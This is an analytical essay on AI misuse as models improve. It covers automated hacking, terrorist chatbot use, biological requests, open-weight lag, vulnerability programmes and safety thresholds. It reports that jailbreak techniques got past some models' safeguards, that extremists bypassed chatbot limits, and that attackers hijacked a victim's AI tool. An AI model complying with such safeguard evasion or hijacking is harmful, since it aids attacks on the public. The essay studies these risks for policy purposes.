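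The company's September 2026 report describes an intruder who had AI agents plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login details in less than six hours. Yet Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's researchers had not seen anyone attack real targets with a fully automated system. Ten weeks later they had seen such a system, on an unprotected server. Its several AI agents turned newly published security fixes into attacks on websites that had not yet installed them, with no person involved in finding the flaw or launching the attack.

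The order of these events matches the growth that AISI measured in its laboratory, so they are some of the best real-world evidence that misuse gets more advanced as models do. But they are only the cases that were discovered. Google found the November system because its operator left the server exposed, and a more careful operator could have been running a similar one undetected for months. The victims seem to have been French websites connected with media, entertainment and education, rather than critical infrastructure such as a national power grid.

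Attackers' methods haven't changed much. Google's researchers say they still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched software. AI makes attacks faster, but it also leaves more traces for defenders to find. The researchers expect it to leave fewer as the models improve.

In November the FBI warned of an open-source tool, used by criminals since at least August, that lets an AI model run several stages of a break-in. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the bureau as saying the tool allows people "with minimal technical expertise" to attack many targets at once. RAND's retest had raised this possibility a few months earlier, but no novices took part in it. The FBI's warning suggests that some novices have now tried such attacks outside the laboratory, though it gives no success rate.

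Criminals also seem to want the better models enough to steal access to them. In September Google's researchers named the cost of premium AI as one of the main barriers for attackers. Some thieves get around it by breaking into companies' cloud accounts and running up AI bills. The charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst. Underground shops resell the access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process. Any buyers who pay the top price, 250 times the lowest, presumably believe the more expensive model is worth it.

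### Chatbots in a war zone

The most violent users on record had old AI tools. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports on 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in north-eastern Nigeria. She found that both of its main factions used AI for much more than propaganda, including advice on weapons, tactics and security and reviews of failed operations. ADF Magazine quotes her finding that specialised units and internal training had made this routine, and that members had got round some safeguards. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, they used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese system DeepSeek.

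In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich dates Boko Haram's use of chatbots to 2023, and the people she interviewed were last involved in 2024. The chatbots of those years were much weaker than today's public ones, and no laboratory would now call them dangerous. But Boko Haram already had fighters, money, captured weapons and years of experience. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told her. "AI gives you accuracy." On this account, a fairly weak chatbot could be useful because the group lacked only reliable advice.

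The study can't show how many more people died as a result. Former members may exaggerate, or credit the chatbot for something an experienced comrade worked out, and there is no similar group without AI for comparison. Juelich says the cases fall short of the mass-casualty attacks that AI companies fear most, but argues that the gains still matter because small improvements across many operations add up.

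*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Juelich's interviews are evidence against the first claim, at least for conventional weapons. They fit the second well, since chatbots are cheap and easy to use.

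People have also used newer tools in wars. Juelich writes that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, used Claude Code in place of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a user linked to Iran who had Claude recommend targets among American naval forces. The same user designed software for mass surveillance inside Iran. In these cases Claude did the work of trained staff, which a chatbot in 2023 could hardly have done.

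### Where the strongest models are missing

That report covers December 2025 to August 2026. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, only one of its cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, the Fable or Mythos class. That case was a campaign to copy a model's abilities into a rival system. In the others, people used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

The worst abuse on record came through models that were not the best available. This is only weak evidence against the claim that danger rises with capability, because Anthropic's limits on access and stronger safeguards gave criminals fewer chances to use the best models. We can therefore infer little from the record about which models criminals would prefer.

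The biology cases are harder still to interpret. In one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 research projects that looked worrying, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, and the report describes five cases in detail. In one, Claude refused to help write a grant application for work that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the work as civilian, but it was to take place at a military institute. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic says that it can't "assert that they intended harm". If misuse means deliberate harm, these cases are only suspected misuse, and some may be legitimate vaccine research. They do show that people with laboratories and training want this kind of help, which the trials with beginners could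 not show.

### Broken malware and unused flaws

Some attackers get worse at their work when they adopt AI. Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security firm Proofpoint, told a Dublin conference in November 2026 that the idea of AI making attackers "better, faster and stronger" was "marketing nonsense" (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*). Her team often finds malware that doesn't run, or that does something quite different from what its code comments describe. One criminal group used to send convincing imitations of American government emails. Since it began using AI, its messages often don't match their attachments, and some are blank.

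Larson also thinks that perfect grammar can make a scam less believable, because real people make mistakes. Other criminals seem to have noticed this too, since the operators of the influence platform asked for deliberate typos.

Her evidence on quality is good, and she accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and larger, which matters because a gang that sends worse emails can still find more victims if it sends enough of them. Proofpoint's researchers also see only the attacks they catch, and a blank email is easy to catch. Anthropic's threat reports have the opposite bias because the company chooses its "most notable and novel" cases, as quoted in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Relying on Proofpoint's examples alone would make criminals look less competent than they are, while relying on Anthropic's would make espionage look more common than it is.

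AI can waste defenders' time even when it fails. On 21 October 2026, developers published fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed attack programs then appeared online. None of them worked, but security teams still had to check each one.

The count of software flaws is more ambiguous. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

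The danger can grow even while the percentage holds steady. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws and the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number they exploit doubles from 700 to 1,400. Google's researchers found a similar pattern by a different method, in which published flaws and attack programs both nearly doubled between January and August. In August they also counted 22 attacks on flaws that had no fix yet, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

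We can't tell from these numbers who used AI, because people still find and exploit flaws without it, and much of the increase in recorded flaws comes from defenders looking for things to repair. The steady share is evidence against the fear that AI would let criminals exploit a rapidly growing proportion of the flaws they learn about. So far, the number of flaws they exploit seems to have grown only about as fast as the number recorded.

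### The victim's AI

The largest theft in this record depended on the victim's own AI system. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported that November. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including fake job interviews, and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own, that it was the only new element, and that nothing else in the operation had needed AI.

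Segal's claim is about what the thieves needed, which may differ from what they used. In 2026, Google's researchers watched a suspected North Korean group approach cryptocurrency companies through fake recruiters with AI-generated photographs. Once inside, the group tampered with the companies' AI coding assistants. Such a group could do without AI pictures, since swindlers have long managed with stolen ones.

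The Binance case still counts as misuse under the definition used here, because someone deliberately turned an AI system to a harmful purpose. But the tool's capability probably mattered less than the access Binance had given it. The case is close to what Marcus warned about in 2023, a system with too much access, except that a skilled human attacker was directing it. It also complicates the idea that misuse depends on how capable the criminal's tools are. Companies give AI systems more permissions as the systems become more useful, so progress can create better targets even if criminals' own tools stay the same.

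### Who does the counting

Almost everything known about misuse of leading models comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic can see what its customers ask Claude, but not what they ask a rival's chatbot or a model on their own laptop. It also decides which accounts to investigate, writes the scoring rules and chooses the examples to publish. In its September report, Anthropic points out that AI providers see things that even governments can't. That is a good reason for companies to publish, but it also means outsiders can rarely check their claims.

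The largest gap in the record is misuse of open-weight models. A person who runs one at home leaves no account or log for a company to check, so the police would normally have to seize the computer to learn anything. The kinds of misuse best suited to these models, including making sexual images of children, are therefore likely to be the most undercounted. The 832 accounts all belonged to people who hacked using a service that monitored them, and the most careful criminals may avoid such services.

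The worst events pose a different difficulty because none of them has happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to judge future risks only by past experience. They propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios before anyone estimates their probability, because nobody can estimate the probability of a risk that nobody has imagined.

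A few years without a major AI-enabled attack is also weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem. If such attacks occurred at random, on average once every two years, there would still be about a one in seven chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's release. For most of those four years, models were much weaker than today's, so the period relevant to current models is shorter.

### Forecasting the first major attack

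In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) at Harvard's Belfer Center consider which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to such an attack, and make nine falsifiable predictions. Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is a co-author.

Casper told Harvard Gazette that they count an act of terrorism as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the first major act carried out with AI's help to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed model. His prediction is as much about safeguards as capability. If he is right, the model will be very capable, but not necessarily the best available.

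He is less definite about timing. He thinks something will eventually happen, and that current trends suggest a credible risk "within months, or a year or two, if not now". Hacking worries him most in the short run. He estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so in October he thought one might match the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, by around Christmas. He is much less sure about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research, but he cites an attack in India whose planners, he says, consulted AI models about making poisons such as ricin.

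The forecast depends on Casper's view that any dangerous AI ability eventually spreads widely. That has been true of fake images and increasingly of hacking, but growing a virus still takes laboratory work, which most novices in the trials couldn't finish. His case is strongest for attacks that take place entirely on computers.

The definition will also be hard to apply. The Binance theft was six times the $1 billion mark, but it was a robbery, and the attackers' skill with AI was not its most notable feature. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 13 people and injured thousands with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. If a similar group did that today after a few conversations with a chatbot, investigators would have to decide whether the attack would have been possible without it. If the group had used an open-weight model, investigators might never find the conversations.

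The forecast covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks. It excludes bombs and guns, though Boko Haram asked its chatbots about conventional weapons. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and should hire terrorism experts to help. Its reasoning is partly commercial, since a major AI-assisted attack of any kind could bring the heavy-handed regulation companies want to avoid.

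## What can keep misuse from rising as models improve?

Casper's forecast depends on defences as well as on models. In SaferAI's formula, defences can lower any of the factors. Checks on users reduce the number of attackers who have the tool, email filters and repaired software make an attempt less likely to succeed, and good backups limit the damage. AI developers control the checks on users, but only while they run the model on their own computers. Other people control most of the other defences.

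### Refusals, monitoring and vetted users

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, run software that screens conversations for signs of misuse, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. These measures are difficult to apply because an ordinary request can help someone commit a crime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a fraudulent email in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The fraudster, like a marketer, has to read people's social media profiles, choose targets and write something persuasive. A model that helps with the email doesn't have the information to distinguish the two. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that refusals will either block too much honest work or fail to stop people who misuse innocent-looking help.

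They accept that refusals make misuse harder for casual wrongdoers. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and only 50 of them are determined. If safeguards stop nine in ten of the casual users but one in ten of the determined ones, 95 casual and 45 determined users remain. That cuts the number of people misusing the model by 86%, a big gain against something like classroom harassment, where most offenders make little effort. But 45 of the 50 determined users, who are the most dangerous, can still misuse the model.

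Some developers' safeguards are much weaker than others'. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The testers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and the result covers only simple techniques, but it still counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that refusals are bound to be brittle. The previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

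In a trusted-access programme, the developer vets the user as well as the request. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lets approved security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes. Someone hired to test a hospital's network security needs much the same help as an attacker, and vetting is one of the few ways to tell them apart. But a North Korean worker hired under a false identity might get access through an approved company. Vetting may also shut out volunteers who maintain important software but have no employer to vouch for them.

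In May 2026 Anthropic said that "no company — including Anthropic" had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. It now puts strong safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 and vets users of Claude Mythos 5.2.

Neither method works once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, because the developer can then no longer control how people use the model.

### Are newer models safer?

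Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared 18 models from American, Chinese and European companies, using "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. Newer models had gradually lower safety scores for hacking and persuasion.

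The hacking tests measured whether a model could complete practice attacks, so a lower safety score there probably reflects more skill. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that developers had become careless. The reassuring part of the result is also out of date, because testing ended on 10 July 2025, and a year and a half later some models can break through a whole simulated company network by themselves.

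GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are much newer than any model in the Shanghai study, but their safeguards are weak. Newer models are usually more capable, but how well a model resists misuse depends on what its developer chose to do. A determined criminal can pick the least protected model that is good enough for the job. One company's safeguards therefore give the public limited protection if another company's model can do the same things a few months later with weaker safeguards.

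### How long defenders have

Several groups have measured how long that takes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before on 70 short hacking tasks, and got about as far as a model nearly seven months older on a simulated attack against a company network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in October, using the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also estimates the lag in general ability.

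| Estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two groups use different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the gap in hacking is still closing. Fasano and colleagues put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only four months before GLM-5.3 came out. If Barry counted back from GLM-5.3's release, he places it with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both may be right, because a model can catch up at one kind of hacking but not others.

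Price matters too. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did much worse on the network, but it might be the better buy for a criminal who can tolerate many failures.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why a lead of this kind always runs out. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so only a few companies can afford it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Someone who wants to misuse AI needs only a fixed level, such as enough skill to break into a particular kind of power station, and it doesn't matter to him if better models exist by the time he gets it.

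She compares this with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs a large amount of enriched uranium, so governments can watch for it. If bombs needed less uranium every year, governments would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough field, since ordinary soil contains a trace of uranium. Each year they would intrude on more people and catch fewer of the dangerous ones. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that home computers can run models that match the best ones from a year or less earlier.

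Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly see what a coming model will let criminals do, and it ends when criminals can get such a model. For attacks like those Mythos Preview could build, the buffer lasted roughly from April to August 2026. Developers can lengthen it by temporarily holding back the most dangerous models, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for example with uplift trials.

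The forecasts can be wrong. Toner thought that the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to doing so. The Active Site trial of mid-2025 then found that AI gave beginners little help in the laboratory. A warning that comes too early wastes little if people respond by preparing for outbreaks, since stocks of masks and better disease monitoring also help against natural diseases.

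A year before Toner, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who has advanced AI gets harder as more companies learn to build it, and that the controls block good uses along with bad ones. They urged people to work on reducing the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic tried to use the buffer. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 companies and other organisations responsible for important software, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. In IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026), Ed Skoudis, head of the SANS Technology Institute, a security college, called it a chance to "drain the swamp of vulnerabilities" before attackers had a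 similar model. But Nick Reese of New York University worried that a list of so many unrepaired flaws would itself be a big target for spies and criminals.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. That flaw could have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website, but wolfSSL's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic and six outside firms then checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated serious and confirmed more than 90% of them.

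Repairs have been much slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a critical count by Patrick Garrity, who has tracked the project since April. By 2 November, Anthropic had recorded 37,966 possible flaws and listed 7,349 of them in its public ledger. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, the ledger held 5,276. It marked 217 as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

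Glasswing is probably doing better than these numbers suggest. In May the ledger's total exactly matched the number of flaws from the open-source scan, so it seems to leave out flaws that companies fixed in their own products, and Anthropic updates it only occasionally. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. Techzine reports that businesses using a separate Anthropic product, based on a publicly available model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But the slow repair of open-source code matters a great deal, because companies build their products on code that may have only a handful of maintainers.

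People are the bottleneck at more than one step. As of October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had manually checked only about 6,000. It has since offered maintainers a tool that lets them request a scan and sort through the results, but this shifts the work to people with even less time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He judged that 19 described no security flaw and that the other six were minor. This is only one project, but its results are far below the 94.2% accuracy reported in the ledger.

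Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that he credits to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But one would also expect few attacks if the project were working, because maintainers who are warned privately can fix a flaw before criminals hear of it.

A published security fix can help attackers until users install it, because anyone can study a fix to open-source software and work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users of its Firefox browser, who number some 200 million. The model built working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. This was an experiment, but the system that Google found in November was doing something similar to real websites.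 Software makers can reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and installing it on users' machines, which no AI company can do for them.

### The case for resilience

Preventing misuse depends heavily on people outside the AI companies, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI. In "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades while people stay in charge of it. Their analysis excludes military AI.

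Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate about risk, and prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may keep rising indefinitely, and want to intervene where capability turns into power. For example, a bank can require two employees to approve every large payment, which gives it some protection against forged emails, whether clumsy or brilliant.

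Some researchers argue that the risk of misuse depends on the balance between offence and defence, not on offensive ability alone. In software, they think defenders usually gain more, because a program's owner can use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks it. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. If developers trained models to be useless at finding flaws, honest owners would lose that help, while determined attackers could train their own models.

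They therefore reject nonproliferation, their word for policies that limit who can have powerful AI. So many organisations already know how to build it, and the cost is falling so steadily, that they expect enforcement to become more and more intrusive. They also think such a policy would be fragile. If only a few companies were allowed to make advanced models, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A single theft of a model's weights could undo the whole policy, after society had put its effort into keeping the weights secret instead of preparing for their spread.

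They recommend resilience instead, which means making harm less likely and less severe when a shock arrives. Their suggestions include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software developers to adopt AI for defence. They admit that encouraging open models and competition could backfire. It would help if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superintelligent system harder to control if one appeared. They want governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

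Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of biological weapons is less convincing. They say that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since the information is already online. The trial of digital biology tasks counts against this version of the marginal-risk argument, because novices with AI did far better than novices with the internet alone. They are right that controls on dangerous materials work the same way whether or not a terrorist has used AI, but controls that were strong enough for a few attempts may fail if AI makes attempts more common.

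### Thompson's objection

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called their essay one of the best and wisest pieces on AI he had read. He agreed that the economy looked much as they would predict, with average growth and American unemployment still under 5%, but asked what would follow if they were wrong. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He worried about dangerous abilities that an AI's developers had not foreseen. He concluded that AI was an abnormal technology, which could require governments to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

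Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and listed three marks of what they call an extraordinary intervention. It acts on harms that nobody has yet seen, it restricts people who aren't the ones doing harm, and it relies on emergency powers or executive orders instead of ordinary lawmaking. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. Thompson had not said exactly which policies he wanted, so they were partly arguing against policies he might not support.

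They used the history of the internet to show how such restrictions can go wrong. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials gradually undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. They also pointed out that programs had been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years before language models. Anyone could download these programs, and they became a standard tool for defenders.

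This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because the older programs mostly reported that something had broken, and a skilled person had to work out whether it was useful for an attack. A model that also builds the attack removes one of the attacker's bottlenecks, and comparing how many flaws each can find would not show that.

The reply also narrows the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that limiting access may be useful in the short run. Toner says much the same about delaying the release of a new capability. All three doubt that governments could keep a capability out of circulation for long, and the estimates of the open-weight lag support that doubt. It is harder to say whether defenders will use the extra time.

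### Whether defenders can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their reply that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A company that adopts AI has to buy it, train its staff and change how they work, whereas a criminal can download a model immediately. So their prediction that AI will spread slowly is reassuring about jobs but not about misuse. Slow adoption is even a reason to worry more about misuse, because hospitals and town councils have to go through it before they can defend themselves with AI.

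The time available looks short by comparison. People who find a flaw usually keep it private for 90 days or until there is a fix. Waiting the full 90 days would use up about three of the four to seven months that AISI measured, before anyone had installed the fix. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare. Tom Uren (2026), who writes a security newsletter, thinks the agencies had concluded that it was no longer possible to keep these abilities from malicious people.

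Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that building resilience may not go smoothly. They recall that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended now. They call Glasswing "important but insufficient". They also admit that resilience needs money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American government has been bad at all three. They think this makes restrictions tempting, because a president can impose them alone. But the government's poor record is also a serious objection to their own proposal, since a strategy that depends on governments doing something they have repeatedly failed to do may do less good than an otherwise worse strategy that they can carry out.

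The case for resilience still holds in hacking, since nobody has a realistic way to keep the models scarce. In biology, though, the balance may favour the attacker. A software company can write one patch and send it to millions of machines overnight, but protecting people from a disease means developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine, then giving it to one person after another while the disease spreads.

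Narayanan and Kapoor propose acting before an outbreak by checking orders for synthetic genetic material, tracking access to dangerous substances and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. Toner adds broad-spectrum vaccines and stockpiled protective equipment. These are good ideas, and beginners' difficulty in the laboratory suggests there may be more time to carry them out than there is in hacking, though AISI warns that its estimate of the open-weight lag applies only to hacking. But one careless supplier can undermine order checks, and a new kind of vaccine can take many years to develop. Temporary limits on access to AI models are easier to justify in biology because few honest users need the riskiest kinds of help and the defences that could replace those limits will take the longest to build.

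## Should rules follow a model's capability or its use?

Temporary limits on access need a rule for when they begin. A company or government can base that rule on capability, so that precautions become compulsory once a model can do certain things, even if nobody has misused it. Or it can base the rule on use and act against people who do something harmful with a model, however capable the model is. Most countries already regulate fire and explosives in both ways. A quarry needs a permit for dynamite because of what dynamite can do, while arson is a crime no matter what tool was used to start the fire.

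### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic describes its 2023 safety policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, the company would have to add stricter safeguards. The level of performance that triggers these safeguards is called a capability threshold. METR had proposed the idea earlier that year, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published similar policies.

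The table paraphrases the thresholds of three of them. Anthropic's biological thresholds are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 8 July. That policy has no threshold for hacking; Anthropic's hacking levels are in a separate framework written to comply with the law, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025.

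| Threshold | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of weapon | Gives human attackers meaningful help with known methods |
| Anthropic, upper | Replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | Runs whole operations alone and develops new methods |
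| OpenAI, "High" | Helps novices create a known threat | Removes a bottleneck to larger attacks, for example by automating them |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with modest resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm |

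Most of these entries describe a model and a person together, so they already contain a guess about use. Google DeepMind's come closest to SaferAI's formula because they refer to expected harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that reduce the risk enough before a model that reaches "High" can be released. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

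Similarly worded capability thresholds can lead to different classifications. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach "Critical" for hacking. On the same day, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in its lower hacking tier, although the model had turned known browser flaws into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic said that the model was getting closer to the upper tier but had not yet shown any new offensive ability. The two models may well differ, but the companies' definitions also differ, and nobody outside the companies can say how much each difference contributes to the different classifications. Despite placing the model in the lower tier, Anthropic blocked offensive hacking in the public version.

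*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 update, objects that OpenAI's "High" level for hacking depends on automation, so an AI that greatly helped human hackers but automated nothing would not reach it. The objection is somewhat weaker now that agents complete whole practice attacks alone, but it still applies to any field where people do part of the work, such as biology.

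### Deciding without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it had reserved for models that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk the way it had for every earlier model. In one trial in the model's system card, people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans for acquiring such a weapon as people with only the internet.

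Acting on a mere possibility makes sense when a missed danger would cost far more than a false alarm. Safeguards are worth their cost if

chance that the model is dangerous × harm if it is × share of that harm the safeguards prevent > cost of the safeguards

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model gives this kind of help, that the help would add $2 billion of expected harm, and that safeguards would prevent half of that harm. The safeguards are then worth up to $100 million (0.1 × $2 billion × 0.5), even though the model is probably harmless.

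The Active Site trial, which began a month later, suggests that these written plans were a poor guide to what a novice would manage in the lab. That doesn't make the decision a mistake, because Anthropic couldn't have known the result and the trial was too small to rule out the risk.

By September 2026 the scores were much higher, but the uncertainty remained. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology exercises, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, and 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, where human experts average 0.22. The people who worked with the model were harder to read:

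- Of three chemistry experts, two rated its help as equal to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the other gave it zero.
- Science fellows at Anthropic used it to plan a dangerous agent, and reviewers found the plans only marginally feasible.
- In a defensive exercise on crop disease, graders could not reliably tell general biologists' work from that of specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

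Reviewers also found that the model's plans were too optimistic and that some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught these errors, while others carried them forward. So a model's danger depends partly on who is using it, which an automated test can't measure. Anthropic treated the lower biological threshold as crossed because it could not rule this out, but judged that the model's weak ideas and poor judgement kept it below the upper one.

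Critics complain that outsiders can't tell what would have changed Anthropic's decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the company that its next model, Mythos 5.2, was also below the upper threshold. In one of Anthropic's exercises, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But he calls such decisions "a function of vibes" and asks what score would have changed the result. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, noted that Anthropic had admitted being unsure how to choose a specific threshold and had shared its list of worrying abilities only with selected organisations. This secrecy is defensible because a published list would help people who want to misuse AI, but it leaves the public relying on a company to assess a product it wants to sell.

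The strongest example in favour of thresholds is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. On 6 August 2026, weeks before release, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). No rule about use could have triggered these precautions, because nobody outside the company had used Astra.

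GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI had rated it only "High". One model's rating is a poor guide to what hundreds of agents can do together. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its whole framework.

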